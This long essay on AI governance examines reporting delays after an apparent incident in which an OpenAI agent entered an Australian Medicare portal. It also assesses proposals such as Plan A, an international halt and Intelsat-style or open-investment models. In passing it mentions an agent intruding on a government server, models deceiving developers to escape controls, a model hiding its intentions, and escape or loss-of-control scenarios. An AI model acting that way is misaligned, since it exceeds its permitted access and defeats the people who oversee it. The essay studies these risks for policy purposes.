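A legal duty to report would have closed only part of the Medicare delay. If OpenAI had been obliged to tell Australia within 15 days of discovering the incident, the notice would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour deadline would have brought it forward to 15 August, still 57 days after the breach. To shorten the 54 days between the breach and its discovery, developers would have to watch their agents more closely during tests, or website owners would have to notice intruders themselves.

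The laws in force or about to take effect also tend to be triggered by serious harm, which the Medicare incident did not cause.

| Rule | Duty to report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities, normally within 15 days | Formally since August 2026, but see below |
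| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, to the state within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | No legally enforceable duty | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
| Australia | No specific duty on AI developers | Bill planned for 2027 |

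The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Mengesha and colleagues write that Article 73 applied from 2 August 2026, the date in the original act. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until the postponed duties apply. The Omnibus did not postpone the separate duties on general-purpose models, and the European Commission can now fine a developer that breaches them up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

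Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights. Reading aggregate health statistics on a government server does not obviously qualify. Even if it did, the report would have gone to the EU rather than the Australian government. How far the act covers a model that its developer uses only internally is also still disputed.

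Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also depends on death, injury or a catastrophe. One broader clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might meet that description, but it would be hard to argue that the Medicare incident did. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the law's strictest duties. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

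It is less clear whether anyone broke Australian law by entering the portal. Australia prohibits computer intrusions, as ITPro notes, but the offences were written for people who intend to break in. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has considered the question. Officials may therefore have had a legal power they did not try to use, which is a different gap from lacking the power.

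### Australia's repairs so far

The Australian government ordered a rapid review on 24 September, soon after the breach became public. The *Terms of Reference*, published by the prime minister's department, covered reporting duties, information-sharing, escalation and whether existing offences were adequate. The government released the review's 18 recommendations 47 days later and accepted all of them.

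Accepting a recommendation can commit a government to very little. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is that officials consider options for criminal reform, including an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Neither creates a duty yet, but ministers have promised more than the recommendations require. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not report incidents rapidly.

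The proposed reporting rule would improve on the American and European ones by covering "misaligned behaviour", meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, as well as cyber incidents. The review also proposes protections for companies that report near misses. Such a rule could catch an incident like the Medicare one even if it did no damage, but the regulator might receive too many trivial reports unless somebody defines which misbehaviour counts.

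The Australian repairs have the bank test's publicity and political backing but not its pass mark. A useful pass mark might require the government to get an AI warning to the right technical team within four hours, at any time of day, and to repeat an unannounced trial until it succeeds. The government has withheld the full review for national security reasons, so outsiders can't easily check whether the 18 recommendations cover everything the reviewers found. The Australian Computer Society has asked where the people qualified to test models and investigate incidents will come from. Without them, the new regulator would start with a means gap.

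Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws. Once the draft bill appears, comparing the documented timeline with its provisions would settle the question better than a general promise.

### Where institutions did better

Institutions fared better in the real events than they do in many scenarios. In *AI 2027*, the government learns of a dangerous system from a leaked memo, whereas OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. The warning came late, but without a whistleblower. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since told Australian legislators that they would welcome a law requiring such reports.

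Existing cyber agencies also helped. Services Australia took the portal offline within a day of confirming the weakness, and the Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI the next day. This fits the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, who judged that governments could improvise more of their response to AI-enabled cyber attacks than to a loss of control. The response network still had to form during the incident. Mengesha and colleagues note that the same happened in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry attack and the COVID-19 pandemic.

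Contact between senior leaders did not make up for a poor reporting channel at lower levels, because nobody was obliged to pass on news of the breach. According to HeadTopics, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, when the company's security team had known about the breach for weeks.

### What a few small incidents can support

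The five kinds of gap are so broad that almost any slow response will show at least one of them, so these events do not prove that the scenarios were right. More specific predictions, such as a report reaching an official who does not know what to do with it, are more persuasive. Other predictions have not been tested. The Medicare agent did not copy itself to rented computers, and nobody had to cut off a data centre, so the incident provides no evidence about whether a government could do so.

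Known incidents may also be unrepresentative. An agent that hid its activity well, or broke into a system whose owner kept poor records, would be less likely to appear in any table of delays, so the known cases may understate how long detection takes. But journalists and politicians pay more attention to failures than to the attempts that ordinary security stopped, which makes institutions look worse than they are.

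The scenarios and the real events differ most in scale and speed. If AI progress ran at 12 times its old pace, the rate assumed earlier for GovAI's scenario, an 83-day delay would span about 2.7 years of progress at the old pace. Officials would probably handle a graver incident faster than one they had rated "low", and the prime minister would not wait nine days to hear of it. But they could not respond until somebody noticed the incident, which took up to 54 days in the Medicare case.

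## How proposed successor institutions are tested

Anyone who proposes a successor institution should first show that repairing the existing ones would fail. Most of the delays in the Medicare breach, for example, have cheap remedies. Services Australia can pay somebody to read its security inbox at night, and parliament can require developers to report incidents. A successor needs a budget, trained staff, new legal powers and people who accept its authority, and it will make mistakes from inexperience when they may do the most harm.

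### When repair is not enough

Repair fails if nobody can give an existing body the missing power, information or speed in time. Congress could let Homeland Security shut down an unreleased model in California, but no American law could let it inspect a data centre in China. Such an inspection would require China's consent and a new agreement between the two countries, even if an existing body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency shared its experience.

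Repair can also fail because the new function conflicts with a body's existing job. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics came to doubt that it could do both, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to a new commission. The Super Intelligence Force could face a similar conflict. Its job is to keep the United States in the lead, so it would be an odd choice for the role of ordering the leading American developer to slow down, and extra staff or powers would not remove that conflict.

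Closing a gap may require both strengthening an existing institution and creating a new one. If an AI model escapes, an existing cyber agency could receive the warning and contact the cloud providers. No existing body could stop two rival countries from racing to build a more capable model. An analyst who doesn't separate these two problems may propose a new institution for work that an existing agency could soon do with more staff.

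Rapid AI progress in a scenario makes it less likely that an existing agency can adapt, but it also leaves less time to build a new one. Even a well-designed successor would come too late for a gap that opens in 2027 if it took years to set up.

### Writing the future in which a proposal works

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, describes a test for ambitious proposals. A proposal's supporters write out, step by step, a plausible future in which governments adopt it and the world is better for it. At each step they ask what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could serve their own interests better by acting differently. If somebody could, the supporters must change the story or explain why that person doesn't do so.

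A simple example is the oversight committee that American developers promised in September. Suppose its auditors find in 2027 that a developer's best internal model has been hiding its intentions, and the committee asks the company to stop using it. The nearest rival is two months behind. The directors could stop and lose their lead, or they could carry on while they seek a second opinion. Because the accord is voluntary, they would lose little by carrying on. For the committee to succeed, the scenario writers have to add something, such as a law that also stops the rival. That law then becomes part of the proposal, and the writers have to explain how it would pass.

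AI Futures Project names six faults in proposals that writing a scenario can expose. One is the "applause light", an appeal to a value that nobody opposes, such as a call for democratic, multinational development of AGI without any description of what anyone would do. Another is the bad analogy, which applies a remedy from a different problem. Retraining helped workers when machines took over particular jobs, for example, but may not help if AI can also do the jobs they retrain for. A third is failing to examine a proposal's consequences. People who want to beat China to AGI often don't say what the winner would do with a year's lead.

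Optimistic assumptions are especially common in plans for treaties, whose supporters forget that countries that would otherwise be racing will look for ways to cheat. Inconsistencies arise when one part of a plan depends on something another part has not yet supplied. Kokotajlo's group found one in its own draft, in which the United States and China agreed to a pause before anyone had the technology to verify it. The group then added an emergency programme to develop that technology earlier. A proposal can also fail to address the main problem. Making developers liable for harm may prevent some reckless products, but it does little once a company believes that switching off a suspect model would give China the lead.

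That last example depends on which danger the writer has in mind. Someone worried mainly about criminals using AI could write a reasonable story in which liability works. AI Futures Project accepts this and says the method suits grand plans better than modest reforms. For a modest reform, it suggests finding a story in which the reform makes a difference, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to contort events to reach it.

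One reader objected that governments don't reliably follow their interests, and cited President Trump's tariffs. The method allows for this, because actors can be ignorant or fail to coordinate, but the writer has to explain why an actor goes against its interests. Otherwise, the writer could save any plan by having a rival make a convenient mistake.

AI Futures Project lists drawbacks of its own method. Readers can't tell from a scenario which details its authors are confident about or which ones the plan depends on, so they may argue over trivia. A scenario also takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing one can make its authors more confident without making them less confused, and they can grow too attached to the future they described. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint in a construction bid, which a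 client should require from every bidder but which isn't enough to win the contract.

The writers also test their own plan. They want it to succeed, and they decide how China, Congress and the companies respond to it. Outside reviewers help, but the test would be harder if an opponent of the plan chose the responses, or if people played each side, as in a crisis exercise.

### Six questions for every proposal

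Supporters of one institution tend to compare its best features with the worst features of its rivals. Asking the same questions about each proposal makes this harder:

1. Which gap does it fill?
2. Who must consent before it can start?
3. How can the parties verify that everyone is complying?
4. What happens if one of them defects?
5. Who can check the institution itself?
6. Can people undo it if it turns out badly?

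The last two matter because a successor powerful enough to control transformative AI could do great harm if someone captured it.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects it before 2030 without intervention, while 2030 is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project.

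Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it assumes the American government makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart the United States when it has reason to. Nothing very important happens before the deal with China. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has to choose a strategy. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the alternatives to a deal as sabotaging China's projects, using some of the American lead to work on safety, racing ahead, or shutting AI development down.

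The president chooses the deal. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models for a while. After long negotiations, training resumes on the condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms. Companies then gain less by racing to make discoveries, because they can't keep them secret. In the interview Rodriguez and Cox posted, Kokotajlo names buying time as the plan's first principle and this "total research transparency" as its second.

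Verification relies on AI chips because few companies can design them and few factories can make them. Both countries send inspectors to the factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. They trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power supplies that large data centres need. This would locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of the chips, according to the scenario. The owners then move the chips to licensed data centres, which the other country can audit with monitoring technology that Alexander thinks would take one or two years to get ready.

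That leaves 1.5 per cent of the chips, which Plan A assumes China hides and uses to build the most dangerous military AI it can. By its calculation, such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. This is one reason Plan A doesn't aim for a permanent pause. Another is that arms control agreements often fall apart. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for instance, about two years after it took effect. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a model that now needs a vast data centre might eventually need only a university's computers.

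The two governments therefore allow progress under a shared ceiling on capability, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI matches the most brilliant people. They keep millions or more of these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on making superintelligence safe. Around 2040, if everyone is confident that the systems share human aims, AI takes control of a few ultimate powers, including the launch of nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy.

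The plan also redistributes computing power. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, reports that the United States' share of the world's total falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent and everyone else's from 12 to 45 per cent. American data centres are mostly in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and Chinese ones are in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other keeps sending them permission to run. If either country breaks the deal, the other can destroy its data centres. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

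### Whether the two governments could do it

Plan A needs the consent of many parties besides the two presidents. It would reorganise an industry that private companies own, in a country where Congress controls spending, courts protect property and the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply chips or the machines that make them, and Canada and Mongolia would have to host a rival's most valuable targets.

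Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that neither China nor the United States has the state capacity Plan A requires. He thinks capacity is specific to a task and that fear among leaders doesn't create it. In his account, China is good at directing companies, land and power towards a goal but badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise but is much worse at commanding industry. Plan A, he argues, assumes that both countries can do all of these things well.

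He also doubts there is a bargain both sides would accept. China would gain access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Inspectors can discover whether a country has broken its promise, but they can't give it a reason to keep that promise after its leaders or relative power have changed.

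The scenario doesn't present Plan A as likely. Friedman reports that the scenario's writers individually put the chance of it happening at 3 to 15 per cent, and that their analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the second figure applies to a deal already in force, the chance that governments adopt Plan A and it avoids both outcomes for ten years is about 1.6 to 7.8 per cent.

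A good plan for a dangerous situation may need several unlikely things to happen, so those odds don't make the plan worthless, but they do affect what the scenario can test. The scenario examines at length whether China would agree, and concludes that it plausibly would. China shares some American fears about AI, and it is currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But the scenario assumes that the American government acts wisely. It therefore tests what might follow if the United States adopted Plan A, but not whether Congress, the courts and the companies would allow that.

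Kokotajlo has accepted part of this criticism. He told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it is easier to achieve and would make an agreement with China more likely. A petition published after the scenario also encouraged him. In it, about 1,000 AI company employees said that governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally.

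This brings him closer to Friedman, who would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and laws that can survive a change of leader. Friedman sees something like Plan A as a possible but distant endpoint. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, also predicts more limited transparency, based on outside auditors, because full publication would destroy much of the value of some of the world's most powerful companies. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, says in Zvi's collection that even a partial or lower-quality version would be useful. If so, the first steps may be worth taking even if the full bargain never happens.

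### If the deal breaks down

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but thinks it could make a failure much more dangerous. The deal holds back software improvements while the world's stock of computing power keeps growing, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. If a country then broke the deal and let AI improve itself, it would have far more chips to do it with.

By the scenario's estimate, ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would therefore make it 25 (5²) times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it 625 (5⁴) times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. Banned algorithms add to the danger because everyone can read about them, and a country that breaks the deal could start using them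 at once.

The threat of destruction is supposed to prevent this, but the victim would have to detect the breach and destroy the data centres within days or even hours. The country breaking the deal could also copy its best model elsewhere first. Davidson worries most that the victim might choose not to act, because it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the other country from quickly rebuilding. Its own would then be destroyed in return, and both countries could lose most of their economies.

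Suppose China's leaders think that carrying out the threat would lose them 40 per cent of everything they value but remove the danger, while letting the United States race ahead might lose them everything. They would carry out the threat only if they put the chance of losing everything above 40 per cent. If carrying it out only halved that chance, because a copy of the model might survive, the threshold would rise to about 57 per cent. Future leaders who were less worried about AI than those who signed the deal might put the chance below either threshold, in which case the threat would not deter anyone.

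China would also have less reason than the United States to carry it out. Both countries keep some chips in storage that the other can't destroy, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal, so China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much.

Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically. This would make the threat more credible but a false alarm much more serious. Friedman already worries that such exposed and valuable targets would tempt countries to strike early in a crisis.

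Davidson raised the problem when he commented on a draft, so the authors knew about it before publication. Their answer is the threat of destruction itself. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive. The authors also prefer more chips to better software because, with plenty of computing power, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, which makes the models easier to supervise. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage but isn't sure which approach is safer. He would begin by limiting chips and improving software slowly, because building data centres later is easier than persuading anyone to destroy them.

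How much this objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. If an intelligence explosion is already almost certain to end in disaster, making it faster adds little risk. If limited computing power would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avert. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. Someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent could accept all his other reasoning and still reject the plan.

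A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's website pointed out a simpler way for incentives to undermine the deal. The scenario gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10 per cent chance of success and concludes that China wouldn't bother. But China might sign the deal because it slows the United States, then run a secret project anyway because it would have little to lose. The scenario already accounts for hidden chips, so such cheating wouldn't necessarily ruin the deal. Still, the comment suggests that the scenario should treat cheating as normal behaviour rather than as a mistake that a sensible government would avoid.

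### Who would run the agreement

Plan A gives much more detail on how governments would watch each other's chips than on how they would settle disagreements. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for countries to decide what their regulators should permit or forbid. If American officials thought a new training method was too dangerous and Chinese officials disagreed, the United States could give way or threaten to destroy China's data centres, but it could not take the dispute to a court or a vote.

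One of the scenario's authors replied to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thought even a loose arrangement of transparency and deterrence, with governments handling disputes case by case, would be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but it leaves an important part of the successor institution for someone else to design, which is a coordination gap by the standard used in these tests.

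Other critics fear that the institution would be too strong. Naam, whose comments Zvi reproduces, accepts that the proposal is meant to avoid authoritarianism but thinks its restrictions would violate the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and privacy. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is less critical. He notes that under mutual destruction a few actors could shut down everyone's computing, including their own, but none could cut off only its opponents. That limits one kind of abuse, but citizens and small companies would still need ordinary courts to protect them from an unfair regulator at home.

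### An international halt

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compare four strategies for the US government in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The government could leave AI companies largely alone, run a national project to build superintelligence first, or rely on countries sabotaging each other's dangerous projects. It could also work with other countries to build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use it to halt that development.

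Barnett and Scher prefer the halt. They think the light-touch approach lets companies race and dangerous models spread, while a national project could lead to war, loss of control or permanent rule by whoever wins. Mutual sabotage might slow everyone down, but governments could easily misjudge how far a rival had progressed. MIRI has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, so the comparison gives little weight to the benefits that a halt would postpone.

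Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an agreement for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and ban dangerous research, but let people keep using current AI. The draft limits a training run to 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would be monitored.

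A halt needs consent from the same governments as Plan A but is simpler to verify in one respect. Inspectors need to establish only that nobody is training a large model, whereas under Plan A they have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training in the same building. The world would also accumulate less of Davidson's dry tinder. But better algorithms could eventually make small groups of chips dangerous, so a long halt requires control over what researchers study and publish, which is much more intrusive than counting chips and harder to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

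AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks it would be unstable and hard to win support for, because it offers countries little in return for their restraint. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Zvi, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown. Plan A and a shutdown both start with governments locating the chips and developing ways to monitor them, so officials could begin before deciding how long a pause should last.

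The ability to halt AI is also easier to justify than an immediate halt, because governments could build the off switch and never use it if AI proved manageable. But somebody would have to control the switch in the meantime, and the agency that monitors the world's chips might find reasons to keep monitoring them after the danger had passed.

### A joint project on the model of Intelsat

Other proposals would have several countries build AGI together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The Manhattan Project, which had a military purpose, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, are more common comparisons, but Forethought thinks AGI, like satellites, will mostly have commercial uses.

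Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 under an interim agreement. Each had a share of the investment and the votes, and the American share, held by a private company called Comsat, began at 61 per cent. Comsat also managed the system, but it could not make important decisions alone. These needed at least 12.5 percentage points of the vote on top of the largest member's share, or 73.5 per cent initially. Members agreed to renegotiate after a few years, and under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes.

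Forethought presents this as proof that a multinational project can build an important commercial technology quickly and benefit both the leading country and its allies. The United States got money, customers and legitimacy, while its partners got a say in decisions and a share of the profits. A similar project for AGI could start with American allies and the countries that make chips, so it wouldn't have to wait for China. It would give other governments some authority over a project that could otherwise be controlled by one company or one president.

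Scenario scrutiny shows where the analogy is weak. Unlike communications satellites, AGI might let a majority owner overpower its partners. Suppose the project succeeds in 2029 and most of its data centres are in the United States. The president could seize them and ignore the other members' votes. To prevent this, the partners would need to keep some control over the project after it succeeds, such as data centres on their own territory or part of the encryption keys that protect the model. An interim agreement also helps less with AGI than it did with satellites, because the first few years may be decisive.

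The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat, and the communist countries set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite systems could coexist peacefully, but two blocs racing to build AGI might not. A joint project without China would therefore provide missing oversight of the leading developers but leave the rivalry between powers unresolved. It could worsen that rivalry if China saw the project as an alliance against it. Including China would reduce this risk but bring back the bargaining problem that Friedman describes.

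### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes relying on an existing institution, the publicly traded company. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would promise not to confiscate foreigners' holdings and would set rules for safe development, and the companies would strengthen their internal governance. Countries could add international agreements where useful and feasible.

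Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but thinks it has advantages over a Manhattan Project, a CERN or an Intelsat for AI, especially if AGI comes soon. It doesn't require anyone to create a new organisation, agree on voting rights or persuade companies to hand over their work. Foreign governments that own shares would gain from an American company's success, so they would have less reason to sabotage it. The model also relies on company law, auditors and courts, which have a long record, unlike untried proposals such as mutually assured compute destruction.

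The disclosure about accelerated research in Anthropic's share filing gives the model some support. A company that wants public investors has to describe its risks to them, even where no AI law requires it to.

Shares distribute money better than control. Ordinary foreign investors would have little say if directors decided to automate research faster than was safe, and many shareholders might prefer the faster course. People with no savings would own nothing unless their governments or pension funds invested for them. The promise against confiscation is strongest while the host government needs foreign capital and respects its courts, but a government with superintelligence might not need the capital or respect the courts. Under the earlier dependence test, investors keep receiving dividends but may lose their leverage over the people who pay them.

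Bostrom's framework can accommodate stronger safety rules but doesn't include them, so an analyst should test it together with a particular regulator. If that regulator is the voluntary accord, open investment does little about the escaped model or the race with China. Open investment does more to address the danger that a few people capture the gains from AI, which Kokotajlo ranks second, after loss of control, among the problems that Plan A should solve.

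### The four proposals compared

Plan A and the halt could provide the most control over dangerous development, but they depend on the agreement that is hardest to get. Open investment could begin soonest and would change developers' behaviour least. The entries below assume that governments adopt each proposal as its supporters intend.

| Question | Plan A | International halt | Intelsat-style project | Open global investment |
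|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap filled | Authority over the race, and knowledge of what each side is doing | Authority to stop dangerous development everywhere | Shared authority over a leading project | Mainly wide ownership of the gains; safety depends on added rules |
| Consent needed | United States, China, chip-making countries, hosts of data centres, companies | United States, China, chip-making countries, most others in time | United States, its partners and the leading companies | Host government, companies and investors |
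| Verification | Tracked chips, audited data centres, published research | Tracked chips, limits on training, monitoring of research | Partners' access to the project; little view of outsiders | Company audits and disclosure to investors |
| Response to defection | Destruction of data centres, possibly factories and robots | Pressure from the coalition, ultimately perhaps force | Votes and contracts, which a host with AGI could ignore | Lawsuits, withdrawal of capital, diplomatic pressure |
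| Check on the institution | Rival governments and public research; no agreed way to settle disputes | Member governments; strong powers over research need separate limits | Partners' votes, if no member can decide alone | Boards, courts, regulators and, weakly, shareholders |
| Can people undo it? | Hard once computing power has multiplied; perhaps impossible after AI takes ultimate powers | Yes, by resuming development, though the monitoring may persist | Members can renegotiate before AGI, but perhaps not after | Investors can sell and rules can change, but AGI itself may be irreversible |

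## Deciding what to change now and what to leave until later

A government that accepts a list of gaps still has to decide which to work on first. It can arrange within a week for staff to read an inbox overnight, but negotiating a treaty may take longer than the period a near-term scenario covers.

### Lead time and warning time

Lead time is the time between deciding to create an institution or capability and officials being able to use it. Warning time is the time between a signpost, an observable event that officials agreed in advance to act on, and the point when they need the institution. Officials can safely wait for the signpost only if the warning time is at least as long as the lead time. If an institution takes 30 months to build and its signpost appears 12 months before it is needed, waiting for the signpost will make the institution 18 months late.

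A government can find the latest safe date to start work on an institution by counting backwards from the date the scenario requires it. If an institution takes 30 months to set up and the scenario requires it in December 2028, the government should start work by June 2026.

Part of the warning period passes before anyone acts. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots and other physical AI, proposes measuring how long a report takes to arrive and how long institutions then take to respond. In the Medicare breach, the report took 83 days to arrive and the response took about five days. If officials need three months to learn of a signpost and another three to agree that it has appeared, a 12-month warning leaves them six months to act.

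Past cases give a rough idea of how long institutions take to build.

| Institution | Starting point | Formal start | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | President Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | Statute in force, July 1957 (nearly 44 months) | First inspection, 1962 (over eight years) |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Taskforce created, April 2023 | Launch, November 2023 (six to seven months) | Tests behind its first technical results, April 2024 (about 12 months) |
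| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 (39 months) | Fines possible for general-purpose models, August 2026 (63 months) |

Diplomacy took up much of the time needed to set up the IAEA. According to the IAEA, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, presented the draft statute to a conference in New York. Eighty-one nations approved it unanimously in October 1956 (IAEA, 2016), but the statute took another nine months to come into force.

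The British institute looks much faster, partly because the count starts at its announcement. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a parliamentary committee that the prime minister had announced it on 26 October 2023. It opened a week later, but it grew out of a taskforce that the government had created in April, according to Markson, in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The first technical results, announced in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, came from tests run a year after the taskforce was created. The institute also needed no new law, because it tested models but had no power to give developers orders.

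The European case shows the risks of acting too early as well as too late. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* criticises lawmaking that takes years while AI changes in months, but also raises the concern that the AI Act was premature and could commit the EU to rules that don't suit AI as it develops.

### Doing the slow parts early

A government can shorten the lead time without building the whole institution. Suppose the 30 months consist of nine to draft a law, nine to pass it and 12 to recruit and train staff. If officials draft the law now, 21 months remain. If the legislature also passes it now, to take effect when the signpost appears, the remaining 12 months equal the warning time, with no margin for delay.

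Countries have prepared treaties this way. Chatham House describes a US-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, that was fully drafted years before countries reached agreement in Kigali in 2016. Having the draft saved time, but drafting does little to shorten ratification, and the amendment did not take effect until January 2019.

### A worked example of regret

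Whether to build now, prepare or wait depends on how bad each mistake would be. Decision-makers can compare the options without agreeing on probabilities by calculating each option's regret, which is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available option would have given in the same world. The minimax-regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policy, using 100 model structures from the published literature.

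In the following invented example, AI advances quickly in one world and slowly in the other. The losses include the cost of the institution and any harm it fails to prevent.

| Option | Loss, fast world | Loss, slow world | Regret, fast world | Regret, slow world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Build at a signpost | 60 | 4 | 50 | 4 | 50 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

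Building now is the best choice because the signpost comes too late in the fast world. If preparation shortened the lead time and cut the signpost option's fast-world loss from 60 to 12, that option's regrets would be 2 and 4, and its largest regret would be smaller than that of building now.

That assumes preparation is free. If it adds the same cost in both worlds, the signpost option is still best as long as the cost is below 6 units.

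A more cautious rule would compare only the worst loss under each option. It would still choose to build now, because the worst loss would be 10 rather than 12, even though building now reduces the loss by only 2 units in the fast world and increases it by 6 in the slow one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) criticizes this kind of rule in general as often too conservative.

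People willing to use probabilities may also favour preparation. Without preparation, building at the signpost has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of the fast world is between about 9 and 11 per cent. If preparation is free, that range widens to between about 4 and 75 per cent, which would include the estimates of many people who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

The regret rule's recommendation depends on which worlds the analyst includes. Suppose there is a third world in which AI advances slowly and a future government abuses the institution. Building now loses 80 units there. The signpost never appears, so the other two options lose 4 and 0, as before. The largest regrets become 80, 50 and 90, so the rule favors building at the signpost, even without preparation. An analyst who leaves out abuse may therefore recommend building too early.

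### Signposts and pathways

Planners can choose a signpost more easily when they know what they will do once they reach it. In 2013 the water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goals, and which measures could then replace it. They begin with steps that keep good options open, and watch for signs that it is time to switch.

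For example, a dike might protect a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. If the sea rises by a centimetre a year and strengthening the dike takes ten years, work has to begin by the time the rise reaches 40 centimetres. A signpost has to appear early enough to leave time to finish the work before the failure.

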